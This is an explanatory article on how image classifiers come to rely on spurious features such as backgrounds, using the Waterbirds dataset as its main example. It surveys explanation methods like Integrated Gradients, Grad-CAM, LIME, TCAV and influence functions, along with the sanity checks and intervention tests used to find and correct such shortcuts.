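# Testing which features a model relies on, and correcting it by changing the training data

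## What does it mean for a model to rely on the wrong signal?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label to a picture. To make one, developers show a neural network thousands of labelled pictures and adjust its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM) in research papers, does this by minimising the average error over the training pictures. This procedure doesn't specify how the network should reach an answer, so the network can get the label right by using something other than the thing the label describes. Researchers have developed methods to find which features of a picture a trained network uses, and to change the training data when it uses the wrong ones.

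### The Waterbirds dataset

The most common test case is Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with a fault built in on purpose. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new scenes. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, carry the label "waterbird" and all other species the label "landbird". The water scenes show oceans and lakes; the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, give the counts:

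| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

Each of the four cells is a *group*, which contains all the examples that share a label and a background. The 184 landbirds on water and the 56 waterbirds on land are the *minority groups*, in which the background is not the one that usually appears with the label.

A model that uses only the background answers "waterbird" for every water scene and "landbird" for every forest. It is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training pictures, or 95%, so someone who saw only that figure would think it a decent bird classifier. But it is wrong on every picture in both minority groups, and it would give the same answers if the birds were deleted.

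The background here is a *shortcut*, or spurious feature, because it predicts the label in the training data but has no stable connection to what the label means. The bird's bill, feet and plumage are *core features* because they are part of that meaning. *Worst-group accuracy* is a model's accuracy on the group where it is least accurate, which is 0% for the background-only model.

Real networks fall somewhere between that model and a proper bird classifier. Sagawa and colleagues used ordinary training on Waterbirds for a ResNet-50, a standard image network already trained on other photographs. It reached 97.3% average accuracy on test pictures and 60.0% on the worst group. When they stopped after one pass through the training data, average accuracy was 93.8% but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, close to the pure background rule. The fully trained network had fitted all its training pictures,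 including the minority groups, so its weakness showed only on new pictures. One explanation is that large networks in general can memorise the few examples that lack the shortcut without learning the core feature (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*).

Published averages on this dataset need care because they are not all computed the same way. Roder and Schweighofer report 93.6% average and 74.9% worst-group accuracy for ordinary training. Their average counts each test picture once, while Sagawa's team weighted each group by its share of the skewed training set. Worst-group accuracy involves no such weighting, but it seems to depend a good deal on the details of training, given the gap between 60.0% and 74.9%.

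### Why an ordinary test misses the fault

Developers usually make a test set by setting aside a random part of their data. A random part of Waterbirds would have the same 95-to-5 split as the rest, so the background-only model would score about 95% on it too. Sagawa's team avoided this by building a test set with half of each kind of bird on land and half on water. The background-only model scores 50% on that set.

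They could do that because they had made the pictures, but most developers don't have that control. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that validation and test data often contain the same correlations as the training data, so average accuracy overstates how well a model will do elsewhere. Their examples include a classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them and a pneumonia detector that used hospital-specific markers on chest X-rays. The markers predicted pneumonia because it was more common at some hospitals than at others.

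In a toy experiment from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three also solve any test set made the same way, so scores on such a test can't show which rule the network learned. When the researchers moved the shapes to new positions, accuracy fell to chance, because the network had learned position.

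Removing the minority groups from Waterbirds makes it equally ambiguous, because either the bird or the background is then enough to label every remaining training picture correctly. Roder and Schweighofer found that ordinary training on this data reached a worst-group accuracy of only 33.4%.

### Two meanings of "cause"

People can reasonably say that the background caused a classifier's mistake and also that a background does not cause a bird to be a waterbird. The first claim is about the model, and the second is about the world.

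Whether a feature causes the model's output is a question of feature causality, and an experiment can settle it. The researcher keeps the bird fixed, changes the background, and runs the model again to see whether the answer changes. Such a deliberate change is called an *intervention*. Causal questions in medicine or economics are often hard because nobody can rerun a patient's illness or an economy with one thing changed. With a model, as *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) notes, the researcher has direct access to the mechanism that turns an image into an output.

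No experiment on the model can show whether a feature is part of what the label means. Steinmann and colleagues argue that this depends on the task. If the task were to sort the same pictures by habitat, the background would become the core feature and the bird the shortcut. They also explain why habitat and label are correlated. A bird's traits influence both where it lives and what people call it, so the two go together although neither causes the other. Other shortcuts come purely from how someone collected the data, for instance if every waterbird picture carried a photographer's signature.

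Before correcting a model, a developer needs to know whether the model uses a feature and whether it should. A bird classifier is working as intended if changing the bill changes its output, but not if changing the background does, and the developer needs to know about birds to tell the difference. A dataset may also contain a shortcut that a particular model does not use, in which case that model needs no repair.

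It is tempting to settle the question about the model by looking for a correlation between the feature and the model's answers. The Waterbirds counts show why this fails. Imagine a perfect model that uses only the bird. Of the 1,241 training pictures with water in them, 1,057 show waterbirds, so this model answers "waterbird" on 85% of them. On land pictures it gives that answer 2% of the time. Its answers follow the background closely, yet the background has no effect on them. The difference from a background-only model appears when one pastes all 4,795 birds onto water and then all of them onto land:

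| Share of pictures labelled "waterbird" | Uses only the bird | Uses only the background |
|---|---|---|
| Existing pictures with water | 85% | 100% |
| Existing pictures with land | 2% | 0% |
| Every bird pasted onto water | 23% | 100% |
| Every bird pasted onto land | 23% | 0% |

The top two rows are observations, and the two models give similar results in them. The bird-only model gives the same share in both of the bottom rows because 23% of the birds are waterbirds wherever we put them.

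The same confusion can affect the tools researchers use to explain models. *CausaLM* (2020) describes how, if positive adjectives tend to occur with some other feature, comparing texts with and without those adjectives mismeasures their effect on a classifier. Similarly, *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) notes that a concept such as "cat" can get a high score because it occurs with a colour that drives the prediction.

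Researchers disagree about when to use interventions. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) argues that methods for dividing a prediction among its input features should always use them, and that methods based on observed correlations rest on a misconception. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the right choice depends on whether the user wants to learn about the model or about the patterns in the data. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas, Jullum and Løland objected that interventions evaluate the model on combinations of features that never occur in the data. For example, a model shown an albatross in a bamboo forest may respond partly to how unusual the picture is. Intervention still seems like the right way to test what a model relies on, but the quality of the altered pictures matters.

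### Why training favours easy features

Networks trained on Waterbirds tend to rely on the background, even though the dataset contains enough information to learn to classify by the bird, which is more accurate. Researchers call the general tendency to learn the simplest of several predictive features *simplicity bias*.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, showed that a network can rely entirely on one signal and ignore another that also predicts the label. They stacked a handwritten digit on top of a small photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Either half was enough to predict the label, and a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy. They trained four standard networks on the stacked images and then shuffled one half at a time across the test set. Shuffling the digits scrambled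 the networks' outputs, but shuffling the photographs had no effect.

A network can rely on a simple feature even when a more complex one would make it more accurate. In a synthetic version, Shah's team measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs. They gave networks a simple feature that allowed at most 95% accuracy alongside complex features that allowed 100%. The networks used only the simple feature and stayed at about 95%, although the same networks reached 100% once the researchers removed the simple feature. Networks may not ignore complex features as completely as this result suggests. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits the digit-and-photograph task and finds that networks do generally pick up the photograph, if the top-ranked components in a spectral analysis of the network are treated as its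 most important features.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it. In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape helped predict the label. When the circle covered four times the area of the square, a ResNet-18 relied on the circle more than an optimal classifier would, even when the circle was the less reliable predictor. This may partly explain why backgrounds are such common shortcuts, since they usually fill more of the image than the object does.

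A two-feature model in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) puts the trade-off into a formula. Let *c* be the strength of the core feature, *s* the strength of the shortcut, and α the share of training examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label. The shortcut dominates learning when

*s*(2α − 1) > *c*.

Each side is the average product of one feature with the label, which sets the size of the first training step on that feature's weight. At the 95% agreement found in Waterbirds, 2α − 1 is 0.9, so in this simplified setting a shortcut only about 11% stronger than the core feature is enough to make the model rely on it more. At α = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the model cannot come to rely more on the shortcut, however strong it is. This is why background swapping pastes training objects onto backgrounds from other pictures, to break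 the link between background and label.

Would more data help? Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The total cost is the length of the rule plus the cost of the errors it leaves, and only the second part grows with the number of examples. A short, sloppy rule therefore wins on small datasets. The switch to the core feature should come when

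number of examples = extra bits needed to describe the core rule ÷ bits the core rule saves per example.

On pictures of coloured digits, the predicted switching points closely matched those of real networks, with a correlation of 0.976. The formula also shows that extra data doesn't help if the shortcut is never wrong in the training set, because the core rule then has no per-example advantage and the network never switches to it. With very large datasets, a network may go on to learn complicated cues that are more predictive than the core feature, but only in the training environments.

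Simplicity bias is not always harmful. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's numbers, on digit images with one misleading pixel. Plain gradient descent has a stronger simplicity bias than the newer Muon. It did better while the pixel was faint, because the digit was the dominant feature, but Muon did better once the pixel was bright enough.

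### From suspicion to correction

Researchers often call a model that is right for the wrong reason a "Clever Hans", after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to unconscious cues from his questioners. Hans got 89% of answers right when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not.

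Pfungst watched the horse, formed a suspicion and then tested it by blocking the horse's view. Work on classifiers follows much the same order, with a repair added:

1. Inspect the model for features it may be using.
2. Change a suspect feature, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the output changes.
3. If it does, and the feature does not belong to the label's meaning, change the training data so that the feature no longer predicts the label, and retrain.
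4. Repeat the intervention on the new model and measure its accuracy group by group.

The last step is hard when the validation data share the bias, because the groups that matter have very few examples. Delzer and Bender found that this scarcity made choosing between models unreliable. In Waterbirds, for example, the validation set is a quarter the size of the training set. With the same skew, it would hold about 14 pictures of waterbirds on land, so each picture would change the accuracy on that group by about seven percentage points.

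## How do explanation methods show what a model is using?

A developer who suspects a shortcut can start by running an explanation method on the trained network. Most of these methods take one image and one prediction and produce an *attribution map*, or heatmap, which scores each pixel or region by how much it contributed to the prediction. Others score the influence of a concept such as "stripes", rank training examples by their influence on a prediction, or alter the image until the prediction changes. The methods define "contributed" differently, so two can give different results for the same prediction without either being wrong.

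### Heatmaps from inside the network

An image classifier computes a score for every label and picks the label with the highest one. The simplest heatmap shows the *gradient* of a score, which is how fast the score would change, for each pixel, if that pixel were slightly brighter. The same backward calculation used in training can compute this for all pixels at once.

A gradient describes only tiny changes, so it can miss a feature that matters a great deal. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a model with a single input:

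*f*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*).

The output rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, although setting *x* to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. A bird classifier could respond to water in the same way. Once a picture contains plenty of water, a little more or less would not change its output.

Their alternative, *Integrated Gradients*, compares the image with a *baseline* that stands for missing information, usually a black image. It moves from the baseline to the image in a straight line and averages the gradients along the way. The score for pixel *i* is

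IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα,

where x is the image, x′ the baseline, F the label's score, and α the fraction of the path covered so far. In other words, one multiplies the change in the pixel by the average gradient. In the example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the change is 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is ½ and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which is the full rise in the output. For a real network, 20 to 300 gradient calculations give a good enough average.

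The attributions always add up to the difference between the score for the image and the score for the baseline. Many different maps have this property, called *completeness*. For example, suppose a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, where the first measures how duck-like the bill is and the second measures how much water is in the scene. The input is (1, 3) and the baseline is (0, 0). The bill number is the smaller one along the whole path, so Integrated Gradients gives the bill 1 × 1 = 1 and the water 3 × 0 = 0. *Shapley values*, a method from game theory, instead switch the features on one at a time in every possible order and average the resulting changes. Here the output rises only when the last feature is switched on, and each feature is last in half of the orders, so each gets ½. The function and numbers come from Sundararajan and colleagues, who call the choice between the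 two answers somewhat subjective.

Integrated Gradients gives the water feature a score of zero, even though setting that feature to zero would change the output from 1 to 0. A score of zero therefore doesn't mean that the model would give the same answer without the feature, which matters a lot to someone looking for shortcuts.

The baseline affects the result too. Because the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero, even if the model relies on a cormorant's black plumage. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, cites a warning that black can be a poor way to represent a missing feature in some domains. Radar is one such domain, since calm water looks dark in radar images.

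Pixel-by-pixel maps also tend to look speckled. One remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the maps for many copies of the image with random noise added. *Grad-CAM*, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, scores regions instead. It uses the last convolutional layer of a network, which consists of many small grids called feature maps. Each grid records where in the image a certain learned pattern occurs. The method has three steps:

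1. Compute the gradient of the label's score with respect to every cell of every feature map.
2. Average the gradients within each feature map Aₖ to get its weight, αₖ.
3. Add up the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight, and replace negative totals with zero.

The heatmap is therefore max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ). Setting negative values to zero removes regions that count against the label, and Selvaraju's team found that without this step the map sometimes highlighted more than the labelled object. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM gives clearly different maps for "cat" and "dog". *Guided Backpropagation*, a gradient method that discards negative values at each layer as it works backward through the network, gives sharp maps that are nearly the same for both animals. Multiplying the two methods' maps gives *Guided Grad-CAM*, which is sharp and depends on the label.

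Grad-CAM's maps are coarse. In the older networks VGG and AlexNet, the grid has 14 × 14 cells, so each cell covers about 16 × 16 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. That is usually enough to separate a bird from its background, but not its bill from its eye. Heatmaps of any resolution also score only locations, so a bright patch on the bird could mean that the network uses the bird's shape, colour or texture.

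*Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (LRP) starts with the score itself and divides it up on the way back to the pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, call the amount that each neuron holds its relevance. A neuron *k* with relevance Rₖ passes this much to neuron *i* in the layer below:

Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ,

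where aᵢ is the activation of neuron *i* and wᵢₖ the weight of the connection. Each neuron thus divides its relevance in proportion to what the neurons below contributed. If a neuron has relevance 6 and its three inputs contributed 5, 3 and −2, they receive 5, 3 and −2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the model's output.

Bach and colleagues define LRP by such constraints rather than by a single formula, and they show that a bad rule can satisfy them. Suppose the neuron divided its relevance among its inputs in proportion to the size of each contribution, ignoring the sign. The three inputs would get 3, 1.8 and 1.2, which also add up to 6, but the third would get positive credit for evidence that pointed the other way. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can produce different maps for two networks that give identical outputs on every input,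 because it depends on how the network is wired.

### Hiding parts of the image

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, needs no access to the inside of the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe a procedure that works for any classifier:

1. Divide the image into *superpixels*, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many copies of the image, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
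3. Run the model on every copy and record the probability it gives to the label.
4. Fit a simple weighted sum to these probabilities, with one weight per patch, and highlight the patches with the largest weights.

The fit minimises Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))². Here f(z) is the model's output for an altered copy z, g(z′) is the weighted sum's prediction from the list z′ of visible patches, and π(z) is larger for copies that resemble the original. Limiting the number of patches with non-zero weights keeps the explanation short.

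Imagine an image with only two patches, an animal and some snow, and a classifier that gives these probabilities:

| Animal visible | Snow visible | Probability of "wolf" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 |
| No | Yes | 0.8 |
| Yes | No | 0.2 |
| No | No | 0.1 |

The formula 0.1 + 0.1 × animal + 0.7 × snow fits all four rows exactly. LIME would give the snow seven times the weight of the animal, and a reader would rightly conclude that this classifier depends mostly on snow in this picture.

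A weighted sum rarely fits a real network this well. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no weighted sum will be faithful if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the image, and they suggest reporting how good the fit is. The choice of patches also limits what LIME can find. If a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, no single patch is responsible. LIME would presumably also miss a colour cast from one hospital's scanner. The grey patches can cause errors too, since the training images may not have contained any.

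LIME did well in an early test on classifiers that were simple enough to read directly, so the right answer was known. Ribeiro's team trained these classifiers on book and DVD reviews, and each classifier used at most ten words from any one review. LIME recovered more than 90% of the words they used. This was an easy case compared with a large image network.

LIME also exposed a shortcut that nobody had planted. A classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" had 94% accuracy on held-out messages, but LIME's explanations highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On ordinary web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%.

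### The husky and wolf experiment

The classifier that recognised wolves by snow, now a stock example of a shortcut, comes from the same paper. Ribeiro's team built the fault in deliberately to see whether people would notice it, though the story is often told as if LIME had uncovered an accidental one.

"Why Should I Trust You?" describes a simple classifier, logistic regression, trained to tell wolves from huskies using features from an early layer of a trained image network. The 20 training photographs were chosen by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier answered "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like. Retellings often put the snow behind the huskies in the training photographs, perhaps because the paper's illustration shows a husky on snow that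 the classifier called a wolf.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had all taken a graduate course in machine learning first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, and the two mistakes were a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. The researchers asked the students whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. The researchers then showed the same ten pictures with LIME's explanations and repeated the questions. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

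| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations plausibly caused most of this large change, but the study had no comparison group that looked at the same pictures twice without explanations. Being asked the same question again may itself have prompted some students to look harder at the two mistakes, and nearly half had thought of the snow before they saw the explanations. The fault was also very easy for LIME to show, because snow fills visible patches of a picture and is easy to name. It would take a different kind of controlled test to show whether explanations help people find a shortcut they have no reason to suspect.

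### Concepts, training examples and counterfactuals

With a heatmap, somebody has to look at one picture after another and guess what the bright patches have in common. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) starts from the other end, with a concept that the user names. To find out whether a bird classifier uses water, for example, a developer could follow the recipe of Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*:

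1. Collect some pictures of water, perhaps 30, and a set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to its boundary is the *concept vector*, v.
4. For each waterbird picture x, work out how the "waterbird" score changes when the activations move slightly along v. This is S(x) = ∇h · v, where ∇h is the gradient of the score with respect to the activations.

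The TCAV score is the share of waterbird pictures for which S(x) is positive. If moving towards "water" raises the model's waterbird score on 80 pictures out of 100, the TCAV score is 0.8.

The calculation uses only the sign of S(x), so a high score doesn't mean a large effect. A concept that raises the class score slightly on every picture gets 1.0, while one that raises it sharply on half the pictures and lowers it sharply on the rest gets 0.5, the same as a concept with no consistent effect. Even a random set of pictures yields a vector, so Kim's team repeated the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and discarded concepts whose scores did not differ significantly from 0.5.

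This guards against meaningless vectors, but a vector can still be mislabelled because it captures whatever the example pictures share. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" concept, the top three were pinstripes, presumably because the CEOs in the example pictures wore suits.

Other methods look for the source of a prediction in the training data. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate what would happen to a prediction if one training example had been missing. Retraining the model without each example in turn would take far too long, so they use an approximation from statistics. Removing training example z changes the loss (the size of the error) on a test example t by about

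(1/n) ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where n is the number of training examples and each ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and roughly speaking it measures how firmly the other examples hold the parameters in place. A positive value means that the example helped, because the model would do worse on t without it. Some later work, such as *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), defines a score by confidence instead, with a positive score for an example whose removal would make the model less confident in its prediction.

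The mathematics behind influence functions assumes a simpler model than a neural network, with parameters that have fully settled. Koh and Liang tested the method on a small network for handwritten digits that had not finished training. They removed influential examples, trained the network further without them, and found a correlation of 0.86 between the predicted and actual changes in loss. The network had only 2,616 parameters, so the result is weak evidence about modern networks.

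Their hospital example shows how the method can help find a shortcut. The task was to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 127 features and about 20,000 training records. Only 24 of the patients were children under ten, and 3 of them had returned. The researchers removed 20 children who had not returned, which left 4 children, 3 of whom had. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. The cause was hard to see from the model's coefficients, because 14 other features had larger ones than the feature that marked a patient as a child. But for a misclassified child, the 4 children in the training set were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential example.

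A ranking like this points a developer to particular records, but someone still has to work out what is wrong with them. That is easy with four children at the top of the list, but it would be harder with a few hundred bird photographs that share a background, a hospital marker and a camera. Koh and Liang leave open how to measure the effect of a whole subpopulation, since their approximation relies on the model not changing much.

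*Counterfactual explanations* go back to Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. Such an explanation is a slightly altered input that would have received a different answer. *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events* (2020) gives the original search as

c = argmin L(h(c), y) + d(x, c).

The computer looks for an input c that brings the model's output h(c) close to the desired answer y while staying as close as possible to the original input x. If the smallest change that switches the answer from "waterbird" to "landbird" replaces the lake with trees and leaves the bird alone, the background affects the answer. This is stronger evidence than a heatmap because it comes from running the model on the altered picture.

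A counterfactual explanation still shows only one way to change the answer. The same model might also respond to the bill, but a search that stops at the nearest solution wouldn't show this. In images, the smallest change that alters the answer is often pixel noise that people can't see. Explainers for images therefore have to limit the search to realistic changes, and they can miss a shortcut feature that their image generator can't produce.

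### From single heatmaps to a model's strategies

Looking through heatmaps one at a time is slow, and a shortcut that affects a small share of the pictures is easy to miss. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, developed *Spectral Relevance Analysis* (SpRAy) to sort them automatically. It works as follows:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image of a class.
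2. Shrink the heatmaps to a common size and shape.
3. Group similar heatmaps with spectral clustering, a method that finds groups from the pairwise similarities between items.
4. Look for large gaps between successive eigenvalues, numbers that the clustering produces. A large gap suggests well-separated groups.
5. Have a person inspect the few groups that result and decide whether each one reflects a sensible strategy.

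The best-known case concerns PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs. Lapuschkin's team compared two classifiers that both did very well on it. One was a deep neural network, and its heatmaps for horse pictures highlighted the horse and rider. The other used Fisher vectors, an older technique, and its heatmaps concentrated on the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag there, a line of text that credited the photograph. (Later papers often call it a copyright tag.)

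The researchers then checked this by cutting the tag out of horse pictures, which greatly lowered the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" score but left the neural network's almost unchanged. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its prediction from "car" to "horse".

The researchers first noticed the tag in individual heatmaps, though SpRAy often gets the credit for discovering it. Applied to all the horse pictures, SpRAy found the tag again without help, producing four groups: horses with riders, tags in upright pictures, tags in wide pictures, and hurdles and other riding equipment. More impressively, SpRAy showed that the neural network was using padding at the edges of photographs to recognise aeroplanes, which the researchers had missed when they went through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. They had added the padding because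 the network required square inputs, and for aeroplanes it was mostly plain blue.

SpRAy separates the tags into two groups because it compares where the relevance falls, so the same tag in a different position counts as a different strategy. Strategies that use different features in the same place, such as an object's colour and its shape, would therefore look alike. Delzer and Bender report that SpRAy struggles with complex features and when the minority groups are very small, as they usually are when a shortcut is strong. Any errors in the heatmaps also carry over into SpRAy's groups.

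### Does the map change when the weights do?

A heatmap can look convincing for reasons unrelated to the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared common heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp transitions without using a trained model. Some of the heatmaps looked strikingly similar to the edge detector's output.

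The main check in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaces a network's learned weights with random numbers and computes the heatmap again. If the map hardly changes, it can't have been showing what the network learned. The paper randomizes the layers in stages, starting nearest the output and working back toward the input. It applies the check to Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, and to small networks that classify digits and clothing.

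Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed the same however much of the network the researchers randomised. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Results were mixed for Integrated Gradients and the simpler method of multiplying the gradient by the input. The outline of a bird remained visible in their maps after several blocks of layers had been randomised, and the maps were still similar to the originals when the researchers ignored plus and minus signs. When they included the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost immediately.

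The outline is visible because Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. With a black baseline, the picture shows through even when the gradients are random. A developer whose Waterbirds model uses only the background could therefore see a neat outline of the bird and wrongly conclude that the model was using the bird.

In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues trained new networks to memorise shuffled training labels. These networks had learned nothing general about digits, but Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant.

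In the eight years since these results, researchers have revised both the test and the conclusions drawn from it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on the task. Its experiments used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object in a trained network and gave visibly different maps for one with random weights, so Guided Backpropagation passed the test. This weakens the case against Guided Backpropagation, but a map that doesn't depend on the network's weights for ordinary photographs is still a poor guide to how the network classifies them.

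*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, includes weight randomisation among its standard tests. It also describes a complementary test in which a researcher changes the input and the network together so that the outputs stay exactly the same. Any change in the explanation is then a defect.

Recent papers show how much the result depends on the similarity measure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of a VGG16 network and tested SplitLRP, a new variant of LRP. Neither the order of the pixels by importance (a correlation of about 1.00) nor the pattern of edges in the map (0.99) changed much, but structural similarity fell to between 0.45 and 0.56. SplitLRP therefore seems to fail on the first two measures and pass on the third. *Playing the network backward* (2026) runs the same kind of test but deliberately leaves out structural similarity.

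Smooth heatmaps cause the opposite problem, because they can look similar overall even when their most important areas differ. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compared the built-in maps of a small medical image model before and after randomising all the weights. The most important tenth of the image patches overlapped by only 10.9%, close to the 10% expected by chance, yet the maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which on its own would look like a clear failure. Integrated Gradients had the lowest cosine similarity, at 0.628.

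Passing the check doesn't make a map correct. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls such checks necessary but not sufficient. For example, a program that used the model's weights to seed a random pattern would produce a completely new map whenever the weights were randomised, even though its maps would explain nothing about the model.

A developer also can't settle the matter by trying several methods and trusting the answer they share, because the methods often disagree. *Position* (2026) cites work in which LIME, Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP (a method that estimates Shapley values) frequently contradicted each other on four real-world datasets. It also cites a benchmark in which many popular methods ranked features no better than random, and a study of chest X-rays in which all seven heatmap methods did significantly worse than radiologists. Using a bigger model doesn't reliably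 improve the explanations, according to *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026).

When a map agrees poorly with a radiologist or with an object's outline, it is hard to tell whether the map is wrong or the model used a different part of the image. Sundararajan and colleagues made this point in 2017 with a picture of a butterfly in which a leaf also contributed to the prediction, but measures based on this agreement remain common. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) compares fifteen attribution methods on nine measures, one of which is whether the highest-scoring pixel falls on the object. A perfectly accurate map for a Waterbirds model that uses only the background would fail that test on every picture.

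## How can one test whether a highlighted feature causes the prediction?

A heatmap that highlights the water in a bird picture suggests that the network uses the water, but testing this hypothesis requires an intervention. The highlight may come from the heatmap method itself, or the network may be responding to the bird's reflection or to the colour blue. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) reports that heatmaps can point to a shortcut even when the model does not rely on it.

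A researcher can remove the feature, insert it into pictures that lack it, or swap it for a different version. These tests can give different results for the same model, so a model may use a feature even if one test finds no effect. Suppose a classifier answers "waterbird" whenever it detects either a duck's bill or water. Removing the lake behind a mallard changes nothing, because the bill is enough, but inserting a lake behind a woodpecker changes the answer. The results would be reversed for a classifier that needs both the bill and the water.

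### Removing the feature

In the simplest removal test, a researcher covers the suspect region with black or grey pixels and checks whether the model's prediction changes. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar test that is commonly used to grade heatmaps. The researcher deletes the highest-scoring pixels first and records how quickly accuracy falls. If the heatmap is good, accuracy should fall faster than it does when pixels are deleted at random. In a comparison the textbook discusses, most methods did worse than random deletion once many pixels were gone, which suggests that covering pixels does more than remove information.

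Covering pixels can also add information. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out some of the 16-by-16-pixel patches in a photograph that a ResNet-50 had correctly classified as a flatworm. The network then predicted "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches they covered. Scattered black squares look a bit like a crossword, so the network seems to have used them as evidence. Jain's team call this distortion *missingness bias*.

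The same problem appeared across 10,000 pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs with 1,000 classes. When a random half of each picture was blacked out, the network's answers were concentrated in a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. With only a quarter of the picture covered, its answers already bore little relation to what remained visible. Covering the least important patches first also changed many answers. So if blacking out the lake behind a gull changes the answer, the black pixels may be responsible, and the change is poor evidence that the network was using the water.

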